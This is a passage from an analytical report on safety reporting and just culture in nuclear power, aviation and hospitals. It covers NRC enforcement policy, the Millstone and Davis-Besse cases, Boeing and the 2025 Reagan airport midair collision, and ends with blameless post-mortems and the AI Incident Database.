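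Critics reply that people who live near a reactor have to trust INPO's evaluations. Utilities fund INPO and supply many of its evaluators, so an outsider cannot tell whether a good grade reflects a safe plant or a lenient team. Outsiders also cannot check whether a utility fixed what an evaluation criticised. Peach Bottom partly supports the critics, because INPO knew for years that the plant was badly run and the public did not.

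The dispute reached the courts after the Critical Mass Energy Project, part of the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the NRC for reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could withhold them. It held that commercial information a company volunteers stays confidential if the company would not normally release it to the public. The judges reasoned that the government would otherwise stop receiving such information. Pilots' organisations make the same argument for protecting safety reports.

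The argument for confidentiality is stronger for some of INPO's documents than for others. An evaluator's opinion of a plant manager would probably become blander if the public could read it. But the facts of a significant event often appear in a public licensee event report anyway, and plants kept operating and reporting while those reports were public. INPO could also publish whether each plant had carried out its recommendations without publishing what evaluators said about anyone. Nobody has compared open and closed evaluations of the same plants, so neither side can prove its case.

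INPO and ASRS also differ in whom their confidentiality protects. NASA, which runs ASRS, keeps a pilot's name from his employer and the FAA. INPO keeps a utility's weaknesses from the public, but an operator whose report goes up through plant management has no similar protection. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant found severe corrosion in the lid of its reactor. The plant belonged to INPO and filed public event reports, yet it had let the corrosion grow for years.

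## How nuclear workers raise concerns and plants correct faults

In April 2000, staff at Davis-Besse photographed rusty deposits that had run down from the reactor's lid, almost two years before workers found the corrosion in the lid itself. The staff filed a condition report, the form American nuclear plants use to record a fault. The report went into the plant's corrective action programme, the system for ranking faults, finding their causes and tracking repairs. The plant restarted with some of the deposits still on the lid.

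NRC rules require every plant to find and correct faults promptly. If a fault is significant, the company must also establish its cause and prevent a repeat.

### One fault, from discovery to repair

In the sample report for the NRC's abandoned system, a shift supervisor found the oil pump's switch locked off and kept quiet. If the supervisor had filed a condition report, it would have gone through roughly these steps, though plants use different names for them.

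1. **Filing.** Anyone on site, including a contractor, can fill in a short form saying what they found and what they did about it.
2. **Immediate check.** A licensed senior operator decides whether the affected system can still do its job and whether the plant has to tell the NRC.
3. **Screening.** A group of managers ranks new reports by significance. An emergency system that could not have started would rank high, while a broken corridor lamp would go straight to maintenance.
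4. **Cause evaluation.** For most reports, staff fix the fault and code it so that analysts can look for trends. A fault of middling importance gets a brief evaluation by one person. For the few most serious, a team carries out a root cause analysis. Here it would ask who left the switch off after the previous day's test, and why nobody checked.
5. **Actions.** Each action gets an owner and a deadline. One might be a new step in the test procedure, in which a second person confirms the switch's position.
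6. **Effectiveness review.** Some months later, somebody checks whether the action worked, for example by inspecting switches after several tests.

A plant typically logs several thousand reports a year, and a large site can log more than 10,000. At 8,000 a year, managers have about 22 new reports to rank every day. If they ordered a root cause analysis for just 1% of them, a team would have to start one every four or five days. Screening matters because a serious fault that managers rank as routine gets a routine repair.

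The programme belongs to the company, so the people ranking a report may include the manager whose decision caused the problem. ASRS and ASAP both involve someone from outside the reporter's company, but a condition report usually doesn't unless an NRC inspector reads it.

### Lighter treatment for faults that plants correct

Some condition reports show that the plant has broken an NRC rule. The NRC's enforcement policy sorts violations into four severity levels, with level IV the least serious. At operating reactors, inspectors grade most findings by colour instead, from green for very low significance through white and yellow to red.

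For level IV and green violations, the inspector can usually record a "noncited violation" instead of issuing a formal notice, which would normally require a written explanation from the plant. To qualify under the policy, a company with an approved programme "must place the violation into a corrective action program" and restore compliance within a reasonable time. The violation must also not be wilful. For violations graded by severity level, the NRC normally withholds this treatment if its own inspectors find a repeat violation that an earlier correction should have prevented.

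The NRC revised the policy in February 2026, but none of the changes listed in the official notice concern noncited violations (NRC, 2026). The condition has the same wording in the draft that the agency's then chairman approved, published with his vote (Wright, in *Proposed Revisions to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Enforcement Policy*).

An airline that wants the FAA's leniency for a violation has to report it before the FAA finds out. A nuclear plant with an approved programme for correcting faults can get a noncited violation even when an NRC inspector found the violation. A company without such a programme normally has to find the violation itself. For violations at this level, the NRC mainly rewards companies for having a reliable way to correct faults, rather than for reporting them.

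The leniency also applies to the company, not the worker who made the mistake. The NRC can treat a wilful violation as noncited if, among other things, a junior employee acted alone and the company's response was strong enough to deter other staff. "Wilful" covers careless disregard and deliberate rule-breaking, so companies are not expected to punish ordinary slips. But the policy may give managers a reason to describe a violation as one junior person's act and to make an example of that person.

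For more serious violations, the NRC considers a fine of zero, a base amount or twice that amount. A company with no serious violation in the past two years can normally avoid a fine for a non-wilful level III violation by correcting it promptly and thoroughly. In other cases the NRC also considers whether the company found the violation itself. The agency still uses its stronger powers. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026) counts 71 escalated actions against companies and individuals in 2025, down from 73 in 2024.

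One part of the policy could discourage a company from looking closely for faults. The NRC does not normally cite a company for failing to report an event it did not know about, but it does if the company knew the facts and failed to realise it had to report them. A condition report is evidence of what the company knew. The separate duty to find faults promptly limits the advantage of not knowing, if inspectors enforce it.

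### Fewer inspections from 2026

The case for treating these violations lightly depends on the NRC knowing that a plant's corrective action programme works. A team of four inspectors used to examine each programme every two years. The commissioners have approved a team of two every three years, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). If visits last as long as before, inspectors' time will fall by two-thirds. The agency's staff had proposed ending the separate team inspection and moving its work into smaller annual reviews. They also reported that inspections of how plants identify and resolve problems produced more findings than any other kind.

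The change is part of a package that cuts safety inspection resources by about 38%. Its supporters can point to the operating plants' good safety record, and the NRC expects to keep at least two resident inspectors at every operating reactor. New screening criteria will also reduce the number of documented findings of very low significance. That may save time on trivial matters, but outsiders will have fewer public records to help them judge whether small faults are accumulating.

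Under another change, a white finding that the plant identified itself will no longer count towards closer NRC oversight, which gives companies a stronger reason to find their own problems. Inspectors will still check the repair.

The agency has also eased some reporting duties. *Enforcement Guidance Memorandum (EGM) 2025-002* (Pham, 2026) tells inspectors not to cite plants for certain violations of the rules on non-emergency reports. The instruction lasts until 23 November 2026, or until new rules abolish those requirements.

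### What protects a worker who speaks up

A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.7, forbids nuclear companies and their contractors from retaliating against employees who raise safety concerns. It protects employees who tell their employer or the NRC about a possible violation, refuse to take part in one after pointing it out, or testify about one. Retaliation includes dismissal and worse pay or conditions. The NRC can fine the company or act against its licence, but it cannot give employees their jobs back. Employees who want their jobs back have to complain to the Department of Labor, normally within 180 days.

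The regulation protects the act of raising a concern, but the employer can still discipline the employee for legitimate reasons. If the shift supervisor had left the switch off himself and then reported it, his company could not lawfully punish him for reporting, but it might still punish him for the mistake. American nuclear law has no equivalent of the FAA's waiver, so he would have to rely on his employer's own policy for protection.

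Workers who don't trust their managers can use the plant's employee concerns programme, which operates outside the normal chain of command. They can also take an allegation directly to the NRC, whose staff assess it and then inspect the plant or ask the company to investigate. NRC staff try to keep the worker's identity secret but cannot guarantee it.

The NRC watches the number of allegations for signs that workers are afraid to speak up. By July 1997, workers at the Zion plant in Illinois had sent it 27 allegations that year, and in 15 of them they claimed that managers had harassed or discriminated against people who raised concerns. More condition reports may mean that workers trust their managers, but more allegations to the NRC may mean that they don't, or that there is more to complain about.

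In a May 1996 policy statement on the freedom to raise concerns, the NRC asked companies to maintain a safety-conscious work environment, in which employees raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation. NRC's *Commission Policy Statements* still lists it. A policy statement sets out what the NRC expects and is not itself a legal requirement.

| | What it asks of the company | Can the NRC penalise a failure? |
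|---|---|---|
| Rule on corrective action | Find and correct faults | Yes |
| 10 CFR 50.7 | Do not retaliate | Yes |
| 1996 policy statement | Maintain a safety-conscious work environment | Not on its own |
| 2011 policy statement | Maintain a positive safety culture | Not on its own |

The NRC can make an expectation binding on a particular plant by issuing an order. In 1998 it found that a supervisor at the South Texas Project had retaliated against four workers. It ordered the owner to assess the plant's safety culture regularly and to consider employees' views when appraising their supervisors.

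In July 2026, the NRC revised its enforcement manual to clarify when it will consider a fine for retaliation and to add guidance on people who raise a concern but have themselves committed deliberate misconduct (NRC, *Enforcement Manual Change Notice*, 2026).

### From Chernobyl to a list of traits

The term "safety culture" entered nuclear regulation through the International Atomic Energy Agency's reports on Chernobyl. The agency's safety advisory group used it in 1986, in its first report on the disaster, and made it a basic safety principle in 1988. In 1991 the group defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that give safety the attention its importance deserves. The definition covers managers and institutions as well as operators. In 1986 the group had put most of the blame for the accident on the operators, but in its 1992 review it gave more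 weight to the reactor's design and to the institutions responsible for it.

The NRC adopted its own statement on the subject in June 2011. NRC's *Safety Culture Policy Statement* applies to suppliers of safety-related components as well as to plants. The policy describes a shared commitment to "emphasize safety over competing goals" and lists nine traits:

- Leaders show a commitment to safety in their decisions and behaviour.
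- People identify problems promptly, and the organisation corrects them.
- Everyone takes personal responsibility for safety.
- People plan and control work so as to maintain safety.
- The organisation keeps looking for ways to learn.
- People feel free to raise concerns.
- Communication keeps attention on safety.
- Trust and respect are common throughout the organisation.
- People question existing conditions and avoid complacency.

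An inspector can check whether a company repaired a valve by its deadline much more easily than they can judge whether people there trust one another. At two plants, considerable damage had already accumulated before the NRC noticed that trust, or attention to problems, had failed.

### Millstone: workers afraid to report

When a reactor shuts down for refuelling, its used fuel is still very hot. At Unit 1 of the Millstone plant in Connecticut, the licence required operators to wait 150 hours before moving fuel from the reactor to a storage pool. They often started sooner. They also routinely moved all the fuel at once, which put more heat into the pool than its cooling system was designed to handle.

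George Galatis, a Millstone engineer, pressed his managers for years about the practice and took the matter to the NRC in 1995. *Time* put the case on its cover in March 1996. By the end of that month, all three of Millstone's reactors were shut down.

Lochbaum (2017), in *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes the investigations that followed by the owner, an independent contractor and NRC inspectors. All three found that problems had accumulated because workers feared retaliation if they reported them. The NRC fined the owner for individual acts of retaliation and ordered it to hire an independent firm to oversee its employee concerns programme. It also imposed a then-record fine of $2.1 million for the plant's many safety problems. Unit 3 stayed shut for more than two years, Unit 2 stayed shut for more than three,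 and Unit 1 never reopened.

Lochbaum, a longstanding critic of the NRC, writes that the agency knew about the refuelling practices and tolerated them until its own inspector general identified the violations. If he is right, a worker who reported the practices to the NRC would have told it something it already knew.

David Collins, an engineering analyst at Millstone, described the plant's recovery in a letter to the NRC (Collins 2004, in *Public Comments*). A new leader, Leon Olivier, required managers to show concern for both quality and workers. Surveys measured whether they did, and Olivier replaced those who could not. Collins wrote that many people considered the result the healthiest safety culture they had seen in the industry. After the reactors restarted, the company ended the surveys, and the NRC did not require it to continue them. Collins doubted that other managers would adopt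 the surveys voluntarily, and compared this to asking your passengers to criticise your driving.

### Davis-Besse: reports that led nowhere

At Davis-Besse, cooling water containing boric acid leaked through the reactor lid and corroded the steel from outside. From 1999 to 2001, a fine yellow-brown dust also clogged the air filters of radiation monitors elsewhere in the reactor building. The filters normally needed changing once a month, but now they needed it as often as every day. Consultants identified the dust as coolant residue and rust. According to a *Plain Dealer* article that Collins enclosed, staff suspected a leak but could not find one. They moved the monitors' air intakes and bypassed a sensor that kept setting off alarms.

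By late 2001 the NRC was worried about cracks in the reactor lids of plants like Davis-Besse and wanted the lids inspected by the end of the year, but it let Davis-Besse run until February 2002. Congress's auditors later concluded that the agency had miscalculated the risk. In early March, workers discovered that nearly six inches of the lid's steel had corroded away, leaving a layer about a quarter of an inch thick to hold back the pressurised water. NRC testing later suggested that the lid could have burst within as little as two months.

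The reactor stayed shut for two years. The NRC allowed it to restart in March 2004 on condition that the owner, FirstEnergy, hire an independent firm to assess its safety culture every year for at least five years. In 2005 the agency fined the company $5.45 million, a record. FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary paid another $28 million in 2006 under an agreement with federal prosecutors over misleading statements to the NRC about its inspections. Juries later convicted two of the plant's former engineers of deceiving the agency.

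Lochbaum puts the owners' spending on repairs at more than $100 million for each plant, so the NRC's fines were a small part of the cost of letting problems accumulate. Those costs evidently did not deter either company in time. A manager who postpones a repair saves money now and may never face the later costs.

In a comparison that Lochbaum quotes, the NRC concluded that employees at Millstone had held back concerns because they feared retaliation, while those at Davis-Besse had raised issues that managers did not deal with properly. A ban on retaliation addresses the problem at Millstone, but it would have helped much less at Davis-Besse, where managers already had the information they needed.

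Collins thought blame then made the recovery harder. He wrote that managers at Davis-Besse had reassigned and dismissed staff to show the NRC that they were tough on safety. Employees there were in danger if somebody discovered their own mistakes, whereas at Millstone the danger had come from pointing out a manager's. Collins worked at Millstone, so his account of Davis-Besse is an outsider's opinion, but any crackdown after an accident carries the risk he describes, because employees can see who loses a job more easily than they can see why.

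### Whether a regulator can require a culture

After Davis-Besse, Senator George Voinovich of Ohio demanded a regulation that would let inspectors measure whether workers and managers put safety first. At a hearing in May 2004, NRC chairman Nils Diaz replied that the agency was not in the business of managing utilities, and commissioner Edward McGaffigan warned that such a rule could be very subjective.

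Their objection is reasonable, because a company is entitled to know what it must do to comply, and Richard Meserve, Diaz's predecessor, had said that five people would probably give five different definitions of safety culture. George Apostolakis, who chaired the NRC's expert committee on reactor safety, answered that the agency was partly responsible for the uncertainty, because for 20 to 25 years it had kept starting research into management and then stopping it for fear that regulations would follow. Collins suggested regulating through surveys of managers' behaviour. A survey would give inspectors a number, but if that number affected how the NRC treated a plant, its managers would have a reason to coach their staff on the answers.

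Lochbaum collected survey results from several plants and from the NRC itself.

| Workforce and year | Result |
|---|---|
| Millstone, 1997 | 11% knew colleagues who would not use the employee concerns programme |
| Davis-Besse, 2003 | 7% could not raise concerns without fear of retaliation |
| San Onofre, California, 2010 | Nearly 25% of those interviewed thought managers would retaliate against people who went to the NRC |
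| NRC, 2012 | 39% did not believe they could tell their supervisor the truth without fear of reprisal |

Lochbaum concludes that conditions at the NRC were at least as bad as at the plants it had corrected. The figures don't quite support that comparison, because the surveys asked different questions and workers at San Onofre answered in interviews with the regulator. The figures are still worrying for an agency that expects candour from others. In 2009 and 2012, only 15% of NRC staff said they would use its procedure for formal disagreement. The NRC revised its Differing Views Program in March 2026, mainly to shorten cases, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Faster answers might encourage more people to use it, provided they don't expect it to harm their careers.

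### When plants comply by rote

After Three Mile Island, the NRC required newly licensed plants to set up a group of five full-time engineers to study incidents at their own plant and at similar ones. The engineers reported to someone off site who was not responsible for producing power. Alfred Marcus, a management researcher, studied how plants responded (*Implementing Externally Induced Innovations*, 1988). His team examined documents from 13 plants and conducted 80 interviews there in 1982.

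Marcus called a plant "rule-bound" if it copied the NRC's standard arrangements and did little more, and "autonomous" if it adapted them to its own circumstances or created a safety group without being required to. At two rule-bound plants, the safety group's engineers worked in a temporary building in the car park and needed visitors' badges to enter the plant. One manager pointed to a large stack of their recommendations and held his finger and thumb a quarter of an inch apart to show how many he had acted on. Two autonomous plants had set up similar groups voluntarily, and their managers acted on recommendations promptly.

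| Average per plant | Rule-bound (5 plants) | Autonomous (8 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported events, 1981 | 92.6 | 49.4 |
| Reported events, 1982 | 109.2 | 45.3 |
| Events due to human error, 1982 | 34.0 | 11.1 |
| Significant events | 4.4 | 3.5 |

Marcus concluded that plants with poor records tended to follow the new requirements by rote and continued to perform poorly, while those with good records kept their autonomy and continued to perform well. He thought more autonomy would probably help the poorly performing plants, but that regulators were unlikely to grant it because of those plants' poor records.

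The gap in human-error events is large, and it remained after he adjusted for factors such as the plants' age, size and profits. But one of his calculations adjusted for all of these at once using only 13 plants, which is little data for separating their effects. The link between a plant's 1981 record and its later approach is statistically weaker. Using the 1981 record, he classified 11 of the 13 plants correctly, but the estimate was only about one and a half times its standard error.

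The data on events also came from the plants' own reports to the NRC, and Marcus acknowledged that some plants report more readily than others. The number of significant events, which are harder to overlook, barely differed between the groups. Good managers could also be the reason for both the better record and the thoughtful response to the NRC. If so, giving a badly run plant more freedom might make it worse. The study could not test this because no plant moved from one approach to the other.

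## What the evidence shows about safety

The case for protecting people who report errors rests on three claims: protection brings in more reports, organisations fix the problems reported, and the fixes prevent accidents. The evidence is fairly good for the claim about reporting, mixed for the claim about fixes, and thin for the claim about accidents.

### From protection to reports

Aviation has the clearest cases. Reports rose about tenfold when NASA replaced the FAA as the recipient in 1976, and Danish controllers reported roughly three times as many losses of separation after the 2001 law. Other things also changed in both cases, but the number of incidents is unlikely to have grown that fast.

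A promise of protection does much less if people don't believe it. Since 2015, EU law has barred airlines from penalising staff for what they report. Yet AVweb's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (2026) describes a survey of 7,200 pilots in which only 11.9% trusted their airline's system for reporting fatigue. About 24% said that when they were too tired or unfit to fly, they flew anyway without reporting it. The European Cockpit Association, which published the survey, named fear of discipline as a major barrier to reporting. The association is a pilots' organisation that campaigns on fatigue, and tired pilots were probably more likely to respond. Reporting fatigue can also mean refusing a flight, which costs the airline more than a report of a past mistake.

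American hospitals have a similar problem. Many adopted just culture programmes in the 2000s, often using David Marx's scheme. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a federal body, collects surveys that ask hospital staff whether their mistakes are held against them. Answers on this subject were 43% favourable in its 2007 results and 47% in 2018. The participating hospitals differed between the two years, but this is a small change for a decade of effort.

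### Boeing: channels without trust

After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Congress ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety culture. The reviewers conducted more than 250 interviews and read over 4,000 pages of company documents. In February 2024 they reported that employees were confused about which of the company's several reporting systems to use and when. Some interviewees doubted that the systems would protect them from retaliation. Senior managers also saw the safety culture differently from the rest of the company.

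Boeing had reorganised the management of its employees who carry out certification work for the FAA, to shield them from interference. The reviewers considered this an improvement but thought managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the rankings that help decide who is laid off. A low ranking doesn't look like a reprisal on paper, so a written ban on retaliation would be hard to enforce against it.

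In January 2024, shortly before the review came out, a plug covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Factory workers had opened the plug and closed it without refitting its four bolts, and nobody had recorded the job. After its investigation, the NTSB asked the FAA in June 2025 to convene an independent panel on Boeing's safety culture, a year and a half after the previous panel finished.

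Boeing's account of what has changed since then comes mostly from its executives. In the Air Line Pilot Podcast episode *Inside Boeing's Safety Culture with Don Ruhmann* (2026), Boeing's chief aerospace safety officer described how its safety management system was spreading across the company. He said non-punitive reporting depends on trust, and that about 200 airline pilots had helped shape the cockpit alerts on the new 777-9. Consulting pilots is a concrete change, but it does not show whether a mechanic would now report a missing bolt.

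The FAA's recent actions are mixed evidence about safety at Boeing. In September 2025 it let the company resume issuing airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the agency taking alternate weeks. The same month it proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague doing certification work to approve an aircraft that the colleague thought did not comply, so that the company could deliver it on schedule. The alleged violations took place between September 2023 and February 2024, so they are weak evidence about Boeing in 2026. A repeated, independent survey of the workforce would be better evidence.

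### More danger or more candour

In spring 2024 Boeing announced that submissions to Speak Up, its internal reporting channel, had risen by more than 500% from a year earlier, and presented this as progress. The increase may have been progress, but it followed the Alaska Airlines blowout, when employees were also looking harder for defects and may have had more of them to find.

The number of reports is the number of incidents multiplied by the share that people report, so a higher total can come from a rise in either. Suppose an airline receives 100 reports of a hazard one year and 180 the next. If radar data show that the hazard occurred 1,000 times in the first year and 900 in the second, the share reported doubled from 10% to 20% while the hazard became less common. Without the radar data, a manager could easily conclude that safety had got much worse.

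Amy Edmondson, an organisational researcher, ran into this ambiguity in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). Nurses and doctors on a larger project were counting medication errors in eight units of two hospitals over six months, and she surveyed the units' staff about how well they worked together. The units with better leadership and working relationships had higher recorded error rates, although she had expected better teams to make fewer errors. The highest rate was about ten times the lowest.

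Edmondson suspected that the better teams were more willing to talk about errors. A research assistant who had seen neither the error figures nor the survey results then observed the units and interviewed their staff. The units he judged most open generally had the highest recorded error rates. This fits her explanation, but eight units is a small sample, and nobody had a complete count of the errors, so some of the open units may have made more of them.

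The surest way to tell whether a change in reports reflects danger or candour is to use a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report, such as flight data or radar. In hospitals, reviewers can search patients' records for signs of harm. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured* (Classen et al., 2011) compared methods on the same patients at three hospitals. Together, the methods found 393 adverse events, of which the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had picked up four. With so few events reported, a doubling or halving of reports wouldn't show whether the amount of harm had changed.

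If no independent measure of safety exists, the mix of reports gives some indication of why reporting has risen. If people are reporting more openly, the increase should be mostly minor events and mistakes that only the reporter knew about, such as those in ASAP's sole-source reports. If operations are becoming more dangerous, reports of events that are hard to hide, such as damaged aircraft, should rise too.

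### From reports to repairs

Charles Billings, one of the founders of ASRS, doubted that underreporting was the critical problem. In remarks quoted by Aerossurance, he argued that organisations already had many signals of failure and needed to agree on how strong a signal had to be before they acted. Aerossurance mentions two incidents, the first in 1972, that showed a Boeing 747 could take off with the flaps on the front of its wings retracted, and a fatal accident of the same kind followed.

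Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, tested which events US airlines learn from. Using records from 1990 to 2007, they compared each airline with itself over time to control for lasting differences between careful and careless companies. Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that looked harmless.

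This is a problem for the argument that near misses provide nearly the same information as accidents. Even if they do, people seem to respond to how frightening an event was. Madsen told The Daily Universe (*BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety*, 2016) that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry does, but that the apparently benign ones might still be overlooked. The study can't show why, and an airline may have investigated a harmless-looking event and reasonably decided that it had nothing to fix.

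People who report and see nothing happen also have less reason to report again. Australia's air accident investigators surveyed 149 pilots who fly firefighting aircraft. The pilots' sharpest criticism was that the agencies that send them to fires responded inadequately to incident reports, according to Australian Flying's *Reporting culture concerns in aerial firefighting pilot survey* (2026). Of those surveyed, 61% said they had experienced an incident during the period covered and 35% said they had reported one, so at least two-fifths of those with an incident reported none. The survey doesn't establish that inadequate responses caused pilots not to report. Since the survey, the New South Wales Rural Fire Service has introduced a safety management system for its aviation work.

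A response also has to deal with the warning. In *Safety listening in high‐risk situations*, Reader and Gillespie (2025) used 45 transcripts of cockpit conversations before crashes and near misses to study how crew members reacted when a colleague raised a concern. They concluded that crews who engaged with the concern could build a shared, accurate picture of the danger. They recommend assessing what listeners do rather than their attitudes, which would also be a sensible way to judge a safety department.

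### The collision near Reagan airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter was flying south along the Potomac River in Washington on the published Route 4. It collided with an American Airlines regional jet, operated by PSA Airlines, that was about to land on runway 33 at Reagan National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. Even a helicopter flying correctly along the eastern shore, at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet, would have passed only about 75 feet below a jet on a normal approach to that runway.

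*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) gave Congress the NTSB's full analysis. Several databases contained evidence of the danger.

| Data | What it contained | Who had it |
|---|---|---|
| The FAA's automated system for spotting risky traffic | Helicopters and airplanes within one nautical mile and 400 feet vertically, 390 times a month from October 2021 to December 2024 | The FAA's air traffic organisation |
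| Radar archive | 348 encounters within 500 feet on Routes 1 and 4 from January 2018 to February 2025 | The same organisation, which had not used the archive to count them |
| Collision-avoidance commands to pilots | About 15 a month near the airport from April 2023 to March 2025 | The pooled database ASIAS, whose analysts did not actively monitor them |
| Airline pilots' ASAP reports | 85 reports of close calls with helicopters from February 2020 to October 2024 | Airlines and ASIAS, with limited access for the air traffic organisation |

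The 390 encounters a month add up to the total of over 15,000 in FLYING's *NTSB Urges ‘Immediate Action’ at D.C. Airport Following Fatal Midair*, which calls all of them near misses. That term is too strong, because two aircraft almost a mile apart may be in no danger and their pilots may be watching each other. The airport had about 944,000 airline operations in the same period, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, so there were about 16 such encounters per 1,000 operations. The 348 encounters within 500 feet are more alarming. There were several times as many of them as pilots' reports, although some pilots may never have noticed the other aircraft.

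The tower's controllers had recognized this warning years earlier, without the benefit of hindsight. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a working group of controllers proposed moving Route 4 or closing the section beside the airport. The group repeated the proposal in later years. Members recalled that senior FAA managers did not explain why nothing happened. The group also asked the FAA to mark danger areas on the helicopter chart, but the agency refused because its specifications reserved the term "hotspots" for places on the ground.

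Between June 2022 and May 2025, the FAA's automated system generated 874 reports for the area and sent them to human reviewers, who classified none as a near midair collision. The reviewers mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and a crew may be following the rules if it says it can see the other aircraft and will keep clear.

The helicopters' operators were best placed to change how they flew, but knew the least about the danger to airliners. The crew of a helicopter without collision-avoidance equipment gets no alert when the helicopter triggers one in an airliner, and the FAA had no established process for telling the operator. One operator that did find out changed its procedures. The Army took no part in ASIAS and did not collect flight data from its helicopters, so it didn't know how often they flew above the route's maximum altitude.

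Army pilots could have reported close encounters themselves. Investigators found a generally non-punitive climate in their units, and pilots said they felt comfortable raising concerns. Yet no pilot in their brigade had filed an operational hazard report in the year before the accident. The pilots gave no reason, and the NTSB recommended a survey to find out why. Their safety officers spent most of their time on ground safety and occupational health, so pilots might reasonably have wondered who would read a report. Removing much of the fear of punishment, as just culture is meant to do, made no visible difference to reporting in these units.

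The tower was almost the opposite case. Its controllers said they were comfortable using their own confidential programme, and people filed 520 reports about the airport between 2011 and August 2023. But some staff of the FAA's air traffic organisation told investigators they feared retaliation for raising safety issues, and one specialist would not speak until her retirement was final. After the collision, the FAA reassigned the tower's managers. The NTSB thought this was inconsistent with the culture the agency claimed to have.

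NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's decisions first in the probable cause. The agency had placed a helicopter route close to an approach path, had not regularly reviewed the route or the available data, and had failed "to act on recommendations to mitigate the risk of a midair collision". The air traffic system also relied too heavily on pilots to see and avoid one another. The NTSB listed the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the tower team's workload, and errors in the helicopter's altimeters as further causes, and the lack of effective data sharing as a contributing factor.

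The NTSB now wants the FAA to define close encounters objectively, publish a database of them, and promptly tell everyone involved when one occurs. A public database would let an airline or an Army safety officer find a dangerous crossing without waiting for the FAA to notice it. Someone would still have to move the route, a change the controllers had been requesting since 2013.

### From repairs to fewer accidents

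Flying has become far safer over the half century in which protected reporting spread. *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) calculates the worldwide risk of dying on an airline flight.

| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million |

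The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or about one in every 5.8 million. The figures vary a good deal from year to year. In 2025, the Washington collision and the Air India crash at Ahmedabad killed 305 people aboard airliners, more than the 244 deaths the association counted in all of 2024.

Confidential reporting can't explain all of this trend, because several other changes could each have prevented accidents without it. The crash of TWA Flight 514 in 1974 led to ASRS, but it also prompted the FAA to require ground-proximity warning systems, which warn pilots when they are about to fly into terrain. Later versions included a terrain map and gave earlier warnings. US airlines had fitted collision-avoidance systems to their larger aircraft by the end of 1993. Jet engines also became much more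 reliable, and airlines began training crews to question their captains.

The causes are also hard to separate. Airlines used reports to improve training, and engineers used reports of false alarms to improve warning systems, so some of the equipment's benefit came from reporting. The table doesn't show how much reporting contributed either. The risk roughly halved from one decade to the next before airlines had ASAP, and it fell faster in the decade after ASAP spread, but the better terrain warnings became standard during the same period.

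Comparing airlines with and without a reporting scheme would be a fairer test, but fatal accidents are now too rare for it. An airline making a million flights a year at the worldwide risk of 2024 should expect 1.7 fatal accidents in ten years, with an 18% chance of having none. If a reporting scheme halved the risk, the chance of a decade without a fatal accident would rise to 42%. Ten years with no fatal accidents, or with only one, would therefore be weak evidence about whether the scheme worked. Nuclear power has even fewer accidents to compare.

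Hospitals harm patients often enough for researchers to measure the rate. *Temporal Trends in Rates of Patient Harm Resulting from Medical Care* (Landrigan et al., 2010) examined a random sample of records from ten hospitals in North Carolina, a state chosen because its hospitals had been unusually active in safety programmes. It found about 25 harms for every 100 admissions between 2002 and 2007, with no significant fall over the period. The study covered safety efforts of every kind, so it doesn't show that just culture in particular failed. Hospitals also tend to choose weak remedies, and better reporting can't help patients much if it only leads to more training.

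Marc Edwards studied just culture itself in *An Assessment of the Impact of Just Culture on Quality and Safety in US Hospitals* (2018). Most of the hospitals he surveyed had adopted it, but he found no sign that adopters performed better. A survey like this records whether a hospital says it has a programme, and a hospital can train its managers in Marx's three behaviours and still punish nurses as before. The survey could also miss a real benefit if hospitals with worse problems were more likely to adopt the programme. The Mersey Care evaluation can't show whether just culture makes patients safer either, because it did not measure harm to patients.

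## How AI developers report and investigate incidents

Software companies had a version of just culture before any of them trained a frontier model. John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, described its approach in *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012). Engineers involved in an outage described in detail what they did, saw and expected, and the company promised not to punish them for it. Allspaw drew on the work of Sidney Dekker. Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes a similar practice and traces it to aviation and health care.

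A blameless post-mortem usually contains a timeline, the effects on users, the causes and a list of fixes. Google advises teams to decide in advance which events require a post-mortem, such as any loss of data, so that asking for one doesn't amount to accusing a colleague. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, deleted a live database by mistake. GitLab's public post-mortem did not name the engineer and also examined why the backups had failed.

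The promise not to punish binds only the employer. The employer also decides which events to examine and whether outsiders can read the findings, so another developer may never learn of a fault that its own systems share.

### The AI Incident Database

Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database to build a shared public record, modeled on aviation's accident databases. Anyone can submit a published report of harm or near harm involving an AI system, and editors review each submission. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) counted 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports in the database in March 2025.

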